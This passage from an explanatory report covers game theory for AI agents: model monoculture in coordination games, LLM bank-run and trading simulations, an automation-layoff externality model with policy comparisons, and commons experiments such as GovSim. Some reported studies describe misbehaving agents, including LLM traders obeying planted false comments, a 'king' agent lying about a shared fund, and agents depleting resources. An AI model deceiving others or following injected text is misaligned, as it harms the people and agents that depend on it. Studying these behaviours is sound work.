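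Game theory therefore predicts that the same similarity helps agents when they must match and harms them when they must spread out. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on 16 language models and 301 people. The researchers asked 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. In one condition, any valid answer would do. In the others, the instructions promised a reward for matching a partner's answer or for differing from it. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition, and the researchers calculated how often two independent answers agreed.

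| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Like people, the models adjusted to the incentives, but their answers were much more alike to begin with. That helped them match and made them fail more often when they had to differ. In their written reasoning, most models correctly aimed for an obscure answer, but this doesn't help if both partners pick the same one. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made no significant difference on average.

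These results date from November 2025, and models that reason step by step were already better than the others at giving different answers. The matching task was also easier than a stag hunt, because every match was equally good and no answer was safer than another. The experiment shows that models easily find a common answer, but it doesn't test whether they would find the better of two equilibria.

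### Language models that share a limited resource

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had groups of three or four language-model agents play a version of El Farol for 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the capacity and recent attendance but couldn't communicate. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by an independent coin flip, the rate would have been 31.25%. Mori and Johnson caution that the comparison between large and small models is confounded, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how randomness was added.

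Those personalities strongly affected how often the agents overloaded the resource. With three agents and room for one, groups of "optimists" overloaded it in 89% of rounds, and groups of "risk-averse" agents in 25%. The agents' moves from round to round were almost uncorrelated in these groups, although Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning makes agents move together. Three agents that each independently request access 80% of the time would cause an overload in about 90% of rounds. The optimists all requested access too often, and independent randomness can't correct for that unless the probability of requesting is also right.

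A follow-up with very small models qualifies the case against similarity. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for between one and six slots. When there were slots for fewer than about half the agents, identical agents that flipped independent coins caused the least overload, and identical agents that learned from experience caused the most, because they could herd in groups of up to seven. When there were more slots, diverse agents that learned almost eliminated overload. However, the comparison favours the coin-flippers, because Johnson set their probability to match the number of slots, which the learning agents didn't know.

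### Runs on banks and funds

A bank run is a stag hunt among depositors. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account. In a simplified example, a hundred depositors each have $100 in a bank that has lent out all the money. The loans will pay back $120 for every $100 lent in a year, but only $80 if the bank has to sell them today. Depositors may withdraw their $100 at any time, and those who wait share whatever is left.

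If w depositors withdraw, the bank must sell $125 worth of loans for each of them, so each depositor who waits gets

1.2 × (10,000 − 125w) / (100 − w) dollars.

This is $120 if nobody withdraws and $100 if 40 do. Waiting is better if fewer than 40 withdraw, and withdrawing is better if more do. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank raises $8,000, which pays the first 80 in full and leaves nothing for the other 20. Depositors who expected a run were right to join it, even though the bank was sound. Investors in a fund face the same problem if early redemptions force the fund to sell its holdings cheaply.

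Because the model has two equilibria, it doesn't determine whether a run will occur. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proposed a solution in *Global games and equilibrium selection*, and Morris and Shin (1998) applied it to speculative attacks in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*. In a *global game* applied to a bank run, each depositor has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the bank's strength, θ, which is the share of depositors whose withdrawal the bank can survive. Compared with withdrawing, staying gains b if the bank survives and loses c if it fails. Each depositor withdraws if its estimate of θ is below some cutoff.

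A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower. From its point of view, any share of withdrawals between none and all is equally likely, so a bank of strength θ survives with probability θ. The depositor is indifferent when bθ = c(1 − θ), which gives

θ\* = c / (b + c).

If a depositor who stays either gains $20 or loses $100, θ\* is 0.83, so a bank that could survive withdrawals by 80% of its depositors would still suffer a run. The argument requires depositors to have separate information. Agents that run one model on one data feed have nearly the same estimate. If they know this, both outcomes are possible again, and a rumour can determine which one occurs.

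Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated bank runs with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. All the depositors in a simulation used the same model and saw only their own position and the bank's overall state. Across seven models, 77% of the banks failed. In a second game, eight creditors decided in turn whether to renew their loans to a borrower, who defaulted in 83% of simulations.

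Here similarity helped the agents coordinate, but often on the bad outcome. All five banks survived when the depositors used DeepSeek, and none did when they used Claude Sonnet, GLM or either of two GPT models. But no model reliably avoided the bad outcome. In the loan game, DeepSeek's creditors caused a default all five times, while Claude Sonnet's did so only twice. When one model makes everybody's decisions, the choice of model can determine which equilibrium a market reaches, but a model's behavior in one market does not reliably predict its behavior in another.

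Fu and colleagues also ran a crowdfunding game in which a project needed pledges from 14 of 15 investors. Despite this high threshold, 77% of the projects went ahead. Investors got their pledges back if the project didn't launch, so they risked little by pledging. P − S in the formula for q\* was therefore small, and investors needed little trust in one another to pledge.

The failure rates don't forecast how often real banks would collapse, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions under which failure was likely unless depositors coordinated. The way the simulation chose actions may also have added to the runs. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation then used that probability to draw the action at random. A depositor that reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds. Low reported probabilities can therefore produce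 a run that no depositor intended. Even under better economic conditions, only 3 of 20 banks survived with four of the models. Letting depositors form coalitions with binding commitments cut the failure rate across all seven models from 77% to 26%.

### Traders that react alike and fast

Correlated errors don't average out, however many agents there are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how correlated real models are by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. It removed the part of each model's trading that pushed the price towards the asset's true value and compared the rest. The variance of the rest was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models couldn't bring it below 0.010. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant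 difference. The link to capability needs confirmation, because all the pairs were drawn from only seven models.

That result is consistent with what Ballestero and colleagues found, that mixing models helps agents differ. They compared copies of one model with a mix of models, whereas Ross and colleagues used different models in every comparison. A market with several models is less uniform than one with a single model, but buying the models from different companies may add little further variety.

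Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single asset. Replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value, so the traders' similarity did no harm when their information was accurate. In another version, every agent received eight comments each round that falsely put the asset's value 25–30% below the displayed figure. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment tested their obedience as well as their similarity. The agents erred together because they had read the same comments, whereas in a bank run each depositor also has reason to withdraw because others do.

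Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, doubts that shared models are the main danger in a market-wide crash. In his simulation of AI investment advisers, the number of effectively independent investors approaches

1 / {(1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]}

as the number of clients grows. Here h is the share of variation in the advisers' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, ρ is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and H measures how concentrated the market for models is. With h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, which is Kohli's figure for consumer chatbots, millions of clients act like about two investors. With perfect diversity among providers (H = 0), they would act like 3.5.

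Yet market-wide selling in the simulation didn't increase with concentration, because the advisers' views mostly moved money from one share to another. The selling came from automated rules that cut every client's holdings when prices became volatile or losses mounted. In extreme cases, agents that applied these rules daily caused falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by advisers with the same views that reviewed each client monthly. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. The conclusion about shared models depends partly on Kohli's assumption that advisers adjust portfolios only slightly in response to their views, which leaves little room for a panic in which a model advises everyone to sell.

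In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) combine common data, speed and strategic complementarity in a game-theoretic model and find that AI makes crises faster and more severe. During the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, depositors asked for more than $40 billion in a single day (Fu and colleagues). According to VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, stress that once took days or weeks to unfold can now unfold in minutes or hours, although AI could also steady the system, depending partly on the objectives people give it. Speed leaves a bank or regulator less time to reassure depositors before withdrawing becomes their best choice, though it doesn't create the bad equilibrium.

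## Automation and lost demand: when each firm's best choice harms all

Firms that replace workers with AI may face a social dilemma, because workers are also customers. Reassurance can't resolve such a dilemma, though it can stop a bank run. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, models firms that cut costs by automating and so shrink the market they all sell to. The players are firms, and AI is only a cheaper way to get work done. Applying the model to an economy of agents assumes that whoever decides how much to automate, whether a person or an agent, aims to maximize their own firm's profit.

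### A private saving and a shared loss

The model has one sector with N identical firms, each with the same number of tasks. A task costs a wage w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. All firms choose at the same time what share α of their tasks to automate. A firm also pays an integration cost, which rises with each further task because each is harder to automate than the last. This cost averages kα²/2 over all the firm's tasks.

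Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost wages, for instance from new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms share total sales equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving s but bears only 1/N of the lost demand ℓ. Tsoukalas describes each firm's share of the loss as "a tiny pinch" in Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap” That Harms Both Workers*.

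Compared with a sector that has no automation, firm i's profit per task changes by

sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − kαᵢ²/2,

where ᾱ is the average share that all the firms automate. Firm i's own choice makes up 1/N of that average, so automating slightly more is worth s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ to it. The firm stops when this reaches zero:

equilibrium share = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms chose one share together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole of ℓ:

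joint optimum = (s − ℓ)/k.

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as both shares lie between 0 and 100%.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task and k is 1. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their wages, so ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. In equilibrium, five firms each automate 0.7 − 0.35/5 = 63% of their tasks, although 35% would maximise their joint profit. If all firms automate the same share α, the profit gain per task is 0.35α − α²/2, which is about 0.022 in equilibrium and 0.061 at the joint optimum.

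| Number of firms | Share automated | Profit gain per task | Workers' income per task (1 without automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 | 0.51 |

In the model, automation by a hundred firms cuts workers' income almost in half, while the firms gain almost nothing. A single firm chooses the joint optimum because it bears all of the demand loss its automation causes. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst over-automation in fragmented industries rather than among dominant technology firms. The monopolist looks so harmless partly because the basic model leaves out its power to raise prices.

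### Why promises would not help

Suppose one of the five firms must choose between the joint optimum of 35% and the equilibrium share of 63%. The table shows that firm's own profit gain per task.

| | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| **This firm automates 63%** | 0.100 | 0.022 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals' automation lowers the firm's sales but doesn't change what it gains by automating one more task. So automating 63% is a dominant strategy among all the shares the firm could choose.

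Falk and Tsoukalas call the problem an externality. Each automated task takes 0.07 from the firm's own sales and 0.28 from its four rivals' sales, and the firm ignores its rivals' loss. They distinguish this from a coordination failure in the narrow sense, where players only have to agree on which equilibrium to play. The game lacks the strategic complementarity that Cooper and John described. Even if all five firms understood the problem, promised restraint and believed one another, each would still gain by automating 63% of its tasks.

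A binding agreement would work if every firm joined. If M of the N firms maximise their combined profit, they take into account M/N of the lost demand, and each automates (s − Mℓ/N)/k. When four of five firms join, each member automates 42%, while the fifth firm still automates 63%. Each member then gains 0.044 per task. The fifth firm gains 0.081, more than the 0.061 it would get by joining, so each firm would rather be the one outside.

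Retaliation could enforce restraint in a repeated game, as it did for the two firms that kept human review. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt it would work here, because rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated and the investment is hard to undo.

Easier bargaining doesn't remove the incentive either. Falk and Tsoukalas consider a proposal to give each worker an AI agent that negotiates with the employer. Such an agent might win severance pay, which would reduce the loss of demand. But the rest of the loss falls on rival firms, which aren't part of the negotiation. An AI provider could do more if it steered the agents of several competing firms together, as in the model by Shaki and colleagues. If it controlled automation at four of the five firms and maximised their joint profit, it would set their automation at 42%.

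### Cheaper AI and more productive AI

If the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the equilibrium share rises from 63% to 73% and the joint optimum from 35% to 45%. Cheaper AI leads to more layoffs, but the gap stays at 28 percentage points because the saving enters both formulas in the same way.

The gap widens if AI also produces more than a worker does. A firm that automates more than its rivals produces more and takes a larger share of sales. When all firms do this, their gains in market share cancel out. Total spending in the model depends on people's incomes rather than on output, so the joint optimum does not change.

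If AI produces 10% more per task than a worker, and spending that doesn't depend on the sector's wages is 1 per task, the five firms automate about 72% of tasks instead of 63%. Their profits are then 0.008 per task lower than if none of them had automated.

These figures measure money rather than goods. The firms in the model sell everything they produce, so lower spending leads to lower prices. In the original example, with outside spending held at 1 per task, the price falls from about 1.38 to 1.28 as automation rises from 35% to 63%. Buyers whose income doesn't come from the sector therefore get about 8% more for their money. These buyers aren't players in the game, and the comparison of profits and wages leaves them out. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates consumers' gains when AI raises output, and they don't claim that more productive AI makes society worse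 off overall.

### Does something replace the lost spending?

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spend a fraction h there, each firm behaves as if the sector had only N(1 − h) + h firms. With five firms and h = 0.5, each behaves as if there were three, and the equilibrium share falls from 63% to 58%. The joint optimum stays at 35%, so a smaller gap remains.

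The single-sector assumption is harder to assess. Falk and Tsoukalas regard it as cautious, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in every other. But workers spend very little of their income in any one narrow industry. If λ were 1% instead of 50%, the gap within that industry would be less than one percentage point, and most of the lost demand would fall on firms elsewhere. The model therefore produces a large externality only if much of the economy is treated as one sector, and an agreement to restrain automation would have to cover that whole sector.

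The result depends most on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it (η = 1), the gap disappears. If they move to jobs that pay 20% more, ℓ becomes −0.1, and five firms automate 72% of tasks when 80% would be best for them jointly, because each firm ignores most of the extra demand it creates.

Falk and Tsoukalas think η is usually below 1, citing a 1993 study by Jacobson and colleagues that found large and lasting earnings losses among displaced workers. Those losses don't show that η is below 1, because the sector's sales depend on total income, and new jobs may raise other people's pay even if displaced workers never recover. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects work to move into a "relational sector" in which customers value human contact, such as tutoring, therapy and house calls by doctors. For example, the number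 of baristas has grown despite cheap home espresso machines. If enough well-paid work of this kind appears, the externality shrinks or reverses.

Falling wages can also slow automation. If the wage drops to 0.6 while AI still costs 0.3, the saving s falls to 0.3 and ℓ to 0.21. Five firms then automate about 26% of tasks, while the joint optimum is 9%. The gap is smaller, but the workers who keep their jobs earn 40% less.

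New competitors don't solve the problem either, because a larger N widens the gap. The threat of automation can also keep them out. Suppose that integration is free (k = 0), that automating a task saves 0.2 and destroys 0.5 of demand, and that workers spend all their income in the sector. With two firms, each would lose 0.25 in revenue per task it automated, which is more than it would save, so neither automates. With three firms, each would lose only 0.17 per task, so they automate everything. If each firm has one task and outside spending is 3, two firms earn 1.5 each. A third firm would earn 1 if nobody automated, but its entry would trigger automation and leave it with 0.7. If entry costs 0.9, it stays out and the two incumbents continue to earn 1.5 each.

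### An automation slump in the whole economy

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model the demand problem for an entire economy. Each firm is so small that it ignores its effect on total demand, as in the Falk and Tsoukalas model when N is very large. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a growing share of their income as they get richer. If firms automate a share J of tasks, workers receive a share 1 − J of national income.

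Let X be what owners spend on consumption and investment. Total output Y equals the spending of both groups, so Y = (1 − J)Y + X, which gives

Y = X/J.

If J is 0.4 and owners spend 40, output is 100 and workers get 60. If J rises to 0.5 and owners still spend 40, output falls to 80 and workers get 40. Keeping output at 100 would require owners to spend 50, but they may not, because they save much of their extra income and weak sales discourage investment. The economy can then be more productive and still have high unemployment.

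A central bank can prevent this slump by cutting interest rates enough to keep everyone employed. Fornaro and Wolf find that the economy then booms, and workers' consumption eventually rises because higher output more than makes up for their smaller share. But keeping everyone employed requires inflation at first. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall, and because nominal wages adjust slowly, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which the central bank in the model can't set. Fornaro and Wolf recommend adding employment subsidies or labour tax cuts, which lower firms' costs and support workers' income.

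They do not predict that AI will cause a slump, or even that one is the most likely outcome. Their model shows how much Falk and Tsoukalas's result depends on nobody restoring the lost demand. If a central bank in the five-firm example kept total sales constant however much the firms automated, ℓ would be zero, and automating 70% of tasks would be best for each firm and for all of them together. The profit gain would be 0.245 per task, but workers in the sector would still lose almost half their income, so restoring demand does not necessarily restore wages.

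### Six policies compared

Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they close the gap between the equilibrium and the joint optimum. The table applies their formulas to the five-firm example.

| Policy | Share automated | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered wages from 30% to 60% | 66% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
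| Workers receive all profits | 58% | 35% |
| Binding agreement among four of the five firms | 42% for members, 63% for the fifth firm | 35% |
| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining narrows the gap from 28 to 16 percentage points because each layoff destroys less demand. It also leads firms to automate slightly more, so a policymaker who looked only at the number of layoffs might wrongly conclude that retraining had failed.

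A universal basic income gives everyone the same payment, with or without a job. It raises sales by a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect whether automating one more task is profitable. A tax that takes 20% of profits doesn't affect that choice either, because the share of tasks a firm automates to maximise profit also maximises 80% of profit. Profit-sharing has some effect because workers spend part of the money in the sector, but no firm has reason to start it alone. If one of the five firms gives its workers a dollar, they spend 50 cents in the sector and 10 cents of that comes back to the firm.

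In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, the founder of the Income To Support All Foundation calls the core idea of Falk and Tsoukalas's paper "genuinely good" but disputes the paper's conclusion about basic income. Falk and Tsoukalas limit that conclusion to unconditional payments from general revenue. They agree that such payments would raise living standards, so a basic income can be worth having even if it has no effect on automation.

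The automation tax works by charging each firm for the harm it ignores. A firm that pays a tax τ on every automated task stops automating when

s − τ − ℓ/N − kα = 0.

At the joint optimum, s − ℓ − kα = 0. The two conditions match if

τ = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N),

which is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 in the example. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the costs they impose on others. If AI also produces more than workers do, the rate has to be higher to offset the competition for market share.

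Owners gain from the tax only if they get some of the revenue back. At the joint optimum, each firm pays 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.098 per task, more than its profit gain of 0.061. If the government returns all the revenue to firms in equal lump sums, they keep the 0.061. If it gives all the revenue to workers, who spend half of it in the sector, firms gain only about 0.012, less than the 0.022 they get without any policy. For both workers and owners to benefit in this example, firms need to get back more than a fifth of the revenue.

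Even a tax set at half the ideal rate would recover three-quarters of the lost joint profit, provided the revenue went back to the firms. The authorities would have to count automated tasks, which Falk and Tsoukalas suggest doing through payroll records, procurement audits and mandatory reporting. But it isn't obvious what counts as one task when a single agent does parts of many people's jobs. If only one country introduced the tax, automation could also move abroad.

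An early abstract of the paper claimed that "only" an automation tax could correct the distortion. The version quoted in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* omits "only". This weaker claim fits the model better, because a subsidy of 0.28 for each task a person performs would discourage automation as much as the tax. The employment subsidies that Fornaro and Wolf recommend for other reasons would therefore also reduce over-automation in this model.

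Unpopular Front argues that the tax is too mild and calls for social coordination of investment. In the model, the tax already maximises joint profit, so that aim gives no reason to go further. Valuing workers' income in its own right can justify stricter limits. In the example, a planner who gave workers' income a weight of one third and profits two thirds would allow no automation. This planner ignores what buyers gain from lower prices, and counting that gain would make the limit less strict.

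If AI becomes good enough, the tax loses its purpose. Suan Dusit University (2026) summarises a June 2026 version of the paper that considers an economy in which AI does most tasks far more cheaply than people. Firms and the planner then both choose full automation, and the policy focus shifts to a basic income paid from profits. In the example, reducing k from 1 to 0.35 likewise makes automating every task best for each firm and for all firms jointly, while workers' income falls to 0.30 per task. The basic income keeps people able to buy what the firms make. It would no longer serve that purpose if machines came to produce mainly for other machines.

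### What the job market has shown so far

Some large layoffs fit the first step of the model. Falk and Tsoukalas cite CNBC reports that Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs in 2025, with its chief executive saying AI had reduced the need for staff, and that Block was laying off about 4,000 people in early 2026, nearly half its workforce. These reports don't show how many of the jobs AI replaced. A reader's comment on Unpopular Front's article suggests AI could become an excuse for cuts companies wanted to make anyway. Layoffs at individual firms also don't show that total employment has fallen, since other employers may have hired the people who lost their jobs.

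The model also requires displaced workers to lose enough income to reduce many firms' sales. By June 2026, too few workers had been displaced to detect that effect, according to Boston University, which describes the model's finding as a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis. The central claim, that firms' layoffs reduce one another's profits, therefore remains untested. The lack of widespread displacement doesn't refute the model, because its prediction applies only if AI displaces workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them.

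Falk and Tsoukalas propose testing for over-automation by looking for falling profits together with mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. But this test could miss over-automation, because profits can rise even when it is heavy, as they do by 0.022 per task in the five-firm example. With very many firms, profits fall below their starting level only if ℓ is more than half of s. To detect a smaller effect, researchers would need to compare firms whose customers lost income with similar firms whose customers didn't.

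Some economists reject forecasts of a collapse in demand. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that basic economic principles rule out a widely shared scenario from Citrini Research, which Falk and Tsoukalas cite. He objects to that scenario rather than to Falk and Tsoukalas's model, which can produce over-automation without a collapse.

The 63% figure is a projection that holds everything else equal, including η, which stays at 0.3 although retraining and new occupations could raise η over time. Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the 2025 Stanford paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* on the early effects of AI on employment, discusses such projections in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. He considers them useful for explaining an idea, but would hesitate to bet much money on them because other things are certain to change.

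## Shared resources: how many agents overuse what none of them owns

In the automation model, each firm reduces the customer spending on which all the firms depend. AI agents can similarly overuse shared computing capacity, electricity and network access. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service with limited capacity that many people's assistants use at once. Each assistant helps its own user by sending more requests, but too many requests slow the service for everyone. AI crawlers, programs that download training data, have already knocked some small code-hosting websites offline this way. Human attention can also run short, as it does when recruiters receive more job applications than they can read.

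### More users, less value

Let X be the total use of a resource, and let each unit used be worth 100 − X, because crowding makes every unit less useful. An agent that uses x units gains x(100 − X). An agent that uses the resource alone does best with 50 units, which are worth 50 each, for a gain of 2,500.

With n users, each weighs the value of one more unit, 100 − X, against the loss of 1 on each of the x units it already uses. It stops when x = 100 − X. Adding this up over all n users gives

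X = 100n/(n + 1), and a total gain of 10,000n/(n + 1)².

| Users | Use per user | Total use | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 826 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 98 |

With ten users, an extra unit used by one of them reduces the other nine's combined gain by about 82, and the user ignores that loss. If all ten used 5 units each, each would gain 250 instead of 83. But if nine of them used 5 units each, the tenth would do best to use 27.5 units and would gain 756.

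The algebra is the same as for firms that choose how much to produce. Buyers benefited when the firms' extra output lowered the price, but nobody receives the value lost when agents overuse a shared resource.

An AI provider that steers its agents for their joint benefit helps them only if it covers enough of the users. If it steered all ten agents, it would restore the total gain of 2,500. If it steered five, those five would act like one user among six. They would cut back, the other five would use more, and each steered agent would gain only 41, half of what it gained without steering.

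*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to H. Scott Gordon, who showed in 1954 that unrestricted competition in a fishery destroys the surplus the fishery could have produced. Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid it, for instance by monitoring use and punishing overuse with graduated penalties.

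### When the resource grows back

A fish stock may not recover from a year of overfishing, whereas a crowded server recovers as soon as the requests stop. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month double, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

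If four agents take 10 tons each, the fifth can also take 10 every month, or take the remaining 60 at once and end the fishery. Let δ again be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with this one. Restraint is at least as good when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, which means δ ≥ 5/6. If n agents share the sustainable catch of 50 tons equally, the condition becomes

δ ≥ n/(n + 1).

A sole owner needs a δ of only 0.5, while each of a hundred users needs 0.99. Even very patient agents can empty the lake, because holding back saves nothing if the others are about to take everything.

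A lake's fish stock can therefore collapse for two reasons. In an incentive failure, agents understand what overfishing does, but each one's share of the future catch is too small or too uncertain to be worth waiting for. In a foresight failure, an agent doesn't work out how its catch affects next month's stock. It acts as if δ were zero and would empty the lake even if it owned the lake alone.

Overuse caused by incentives needs to be modeled as a game among several users, and in that model reducing the number of users should help. Overuse caused by poor foresight needs a model of a single short-sighted decision-maker, in which explaining the consequences should help.

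### Agents that run down what they will need

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, with five copies of one model in each simulation. The agents could talk after each month's catch. The study also simulated a shared pasture and a polluted river, using the same mathematics as the fishery. The main measure was the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months. GPT-4o did best with 53%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. The share was zero for most models.

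Many groups emptied the lake in the first month, which gave each agent 20 tons. Restraint would have given each 120 tons over the year, so even a selfish agent had good reason to prefer it. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents' inability to think through the long-term effects of their actions.

Piatti and colleagues' best evidence is a prompt that improved survival without changing any payoffs. It stated that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. They present this as a moral principle: consider what would happen if everybody did the same. But the prompt also included the sustainable limit, so it may have helped mainly by giving agents a figure they had failed to calculate.

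*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setup. Large models could sustain the stock with or without the prompt, while small models failed without it. We would expect this if foresight improves with capability.

In another test, Piatti and colleagues had a newcomer join four GPT-4o agents after three months and instructed it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the established agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

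Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to separate selfishness from impatience. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running, and the agents couldn't communicate. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve per round. The reserve refilled fastest when half full, and the researchers varied how quickly it refilled.

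The average amount by which the reserve fell below half full was almost zero as long as the fastest refill rate covered demand. When demand was 10% above that rate, this gap was between 13% and 36%, depending on the model. At 20% above, it was between 39% and 58%, and the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs. At the start of those runs, each agent could have closed the shortfall by saving less than half a kilowatt-hour out of its nightly need of 10.

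The researchers then calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Such users would preserve the reserve if they valued electricity ten rounds ahead at 60% of its present value (δ = 0.95 per round). If they valued it at 35% (δ = 0.90), they would deplete the reserve about as much as the language models did. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Poor planning, misunderstanding how the reserve refills and failure to coordinate could each have produced it, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 46% to 10% but didn't significantly change the other two models' gaps.

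### Hundreds of agents

Willis and colleagues studied larger groups by having models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described strategies in words and then turned them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. Groups of 4 to 256 strategies then played for 20 rounds.

In the shared-resource game, each agent takes either half of its equal share of the stock or all of it. If everyone takes half, the stock recovers fully. An agent that takes its whole share once doubles its catch for that round but leaves a smaller stock for later. If all agents take half from then on, the formulas imply that the agent eventually loses about 35% of its extra catch to the smaller stock in a group of four, and less than 2% in a group of 64. The agent gains from overuse in both cases, but in the larger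 group the other agents bear almost all of the loss.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and the kind of instruction that earned others more, to see which strategies would spread. They measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%). Welfare in the shared-resource game settled at 91% in groups of four but at 15% in groups of 64, where 81% of users had chosen selfish instructions. Small groups did better probably because some consisted entirely of agents that served the group, and their high earnings led other users to copy them.

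This decline is mostly an incentive failure. When all agents were instructed to serve their group, Claude's and GPT's strategies achieved high welfare at every group size. With the same instructions, Gemini's strategies reached only about 50% in groups of 64, which suggests that some of them were badly designed for large groups. The experiment allowed only two levels of use, and agents couldn't communicate, so it doesn't show how large groups would behave if they could negotiate limits.

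### When one agent has more power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested 11 models, each in a group of four copies where one copy had an advantage over the rest. The four agents shared a fund of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they left in it doubled, up to $120. Each agent earned $1 for every $3 it took, plus 25 cents for every dollar left in the fund.

In one version, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In another, a "king" also chose last but could take everything left. In a third, the king could lie to the others about the size of the fund. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in a game among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5 preserved the fund in every run with equals or a boss, but in none with a king.

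Borah attributes the collapses to the powerful agents' behaviour rather than to poor reasoning. In separate tests, six models chose a sustainable strategy over immediate maximum use in 92–96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini also picked a sustainable amount every time it was asked, but its fund collapsed within a round or two under a king.

But the payoffs gave the king little reason to empty the fund early. If the other three each take $15, a king who also takes $15 earns $20 in every round. Taking the remaining $75 earns $25 once and nothing afterwards, so it is the better choice only in the last round. In runs that lasted, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the end. A king has less reason to hold back if the others take as much as they can, but if they show restraint, an early collapse looks like a language model failing to apply what it knows. A game-theoretic model with fully rational players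 would not predict this failure, and a test of whether the agents understand the rules would not detect it.

### Rules the agents write themselves

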